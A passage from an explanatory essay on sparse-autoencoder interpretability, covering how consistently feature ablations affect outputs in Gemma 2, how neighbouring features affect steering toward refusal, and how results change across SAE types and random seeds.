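A causal test on a few prompts may not predict what a feature does elsewhere. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this in Gemma 2 2B. They took a feature at layer 12, removed it from up to 64 contexts in which it was active, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed each time. If $\Delta_i$ is the list of changes in context $i$, the consistency of the feature's effect over $n$ contexts is the average cosine similarity between pairs,

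$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k) .$$

A value of $C$ near 1 means that removing the feature changes the output scores in nearly the same direction in every context. If two contexts gave identical changes and a third gave a change at right angles to both, $C$ would be one third. $C$ doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a feature can be consistent in direction and still have a much larger effect in some contexts than in others.

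They tested features involved in recalling which country a city is in, and features that are active when the model copies, looks up or translates something in the prompt. Only 25 of the 10,632 country features with enough data had an effect with one steady direction, as did 3 of the 239 features from the other tasks. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another should raise different scores. It is more surprising for facts about countries. Of the country features, 14% to 36% had effects confined to a few directions, depending on the type of SAE, but most showed no clear pattern.

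A feature can cause a behaviour even if its effects are too inconsistent for researchers to use it to control that behaviour reliably. For every task and SAE, accuracy fell further when Hoang and colleagues removed the selected copying, lookup and translation features together than when they removed equally active sets of other features.

Hoang and colleagues didn't test refusal, which may be an easier case. Models open most refusals with similar words whatever the request, and feature 2191 produced the same kind of opening for 30 different questions. But refusals vary more after the opening. In the hugging example, different features led the model to refuse for different reasons, so a feature's effect on whether the model refuses could be more consistent than its effect on the text.

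### A push that moves the neighbours too

Adding a feature's direction to an activation also changes the activation along any similar direction. For example, if a second feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the first, adding the first at strength 5 also moves the activation by 2 along the second. If the model then refuses, the second feature may have partly caused the refusal.

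Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found evidence that a feature's neighbours in the dictionary affect how easily steering with it causes refusal. For each feature, they looked for the smallest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They measured crowding as the feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions tended to need less strength. At layer 20, the rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.29 in Gemma 2 2B and −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B. The correlation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and in Qwen3 8B crowding predicted only whether a feature could produce the ten-point increase.

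Khan and colleagues suggest that the neighbours of a refusal feature often affect refusal too, so steering with one feature uses several at once. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish it, because features in crowded regions might also represent concepts more important to the model. Testing the explanation would require steering with only the part of a feature's direction that its neighbours don't share.

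The study also shows how easily a feature can pass a steering test. At layer 20, 88 of the 100 features tested in Gemma 2 2B and 73 of the 75 in Gemma 2 9B reached the threshold. In Llama, all 300 did. The high success rate is not surprising, because Khan and colleagues had already selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts and that shifted the model's output. Their controls checked the correlation with crowding, but not whether random directions of the same strength would also raise refusals. Their keyword test also caught only 57.5% of refusals. If almost any selected feature can cause refusal when someone adds enough of it, success is weak evidence about which features the model normally uses.

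This makes Kazei's comparison more useful than the success of feature 2191 alone would suggest. The apology feature was on the same list and active on nearly every refusal, but it failed at strengths where feature 2191 succeeded. Random directions also had little effect when the norm of the added vector was no larger than that of the activation.

### Would another dictionary give the same list?

All of these tests start from the features in a particular dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* showed that changing only the random seed can replace most of those features. TopK SAEs, including the kind that contains feature 2191, were more sensitive to the seed than an older design.

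The type of SAE can also affect how important the listed features appear. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the prompt assigns labels to groups of trigger words, and the model must correctly label a new list of words. They used the same rule to select features from three types of SAE for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, then removed those features. They used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

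| Type of SAE | Features selected | Accuracy after removing them | Accuracy after removing random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7% |

The model and the task were the same in all three cases. Someone with only the ReLU SAE would conclude that 25 features contribute moderately, while someone with only the TopK SAE would conclude that the model can hardly do the task without nine features. Both would have run a proper causal test with a random control. The test shows what removing those features does, but not that the dictionary divides the model's activations the way the model uses them. Hoang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which SAEs with frozen random components did about as well as fully trained ones at causal editing.

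There is good evidence that Qwen3-1.7B has a direction that makes it begin with "As", whichever SAE dictionary one uses. Kazei also trained a vector, without using an SAE, to make refusal openings as likely as possible. This vector had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with feature 2191, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. But another SAE might divide that direction among several features for different openings, or combine the features for politeness and apology into one.

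Conclusions that a feature is missing are even less certain. Kazei searched the same dictionary for a feature that marks wrong answers, the way feature 2191 marks refusals, and found only features for topics, phrasing and formatting. But the SAE explained just half the variance of these activations, and its developers had trained it on the base model instead of the chat model. A feature for wrong answers could be in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

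In Phi-3 Mini, the methods that agreed shared a dictionary. A stronger check would be to train a second SAE, look for directions close to the original ones, and test whether they have the same effect. The two SAEs may still split the refusal vector into different numbers of features, as the chat and web-text dictionaries did for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, so there is no single correct number.
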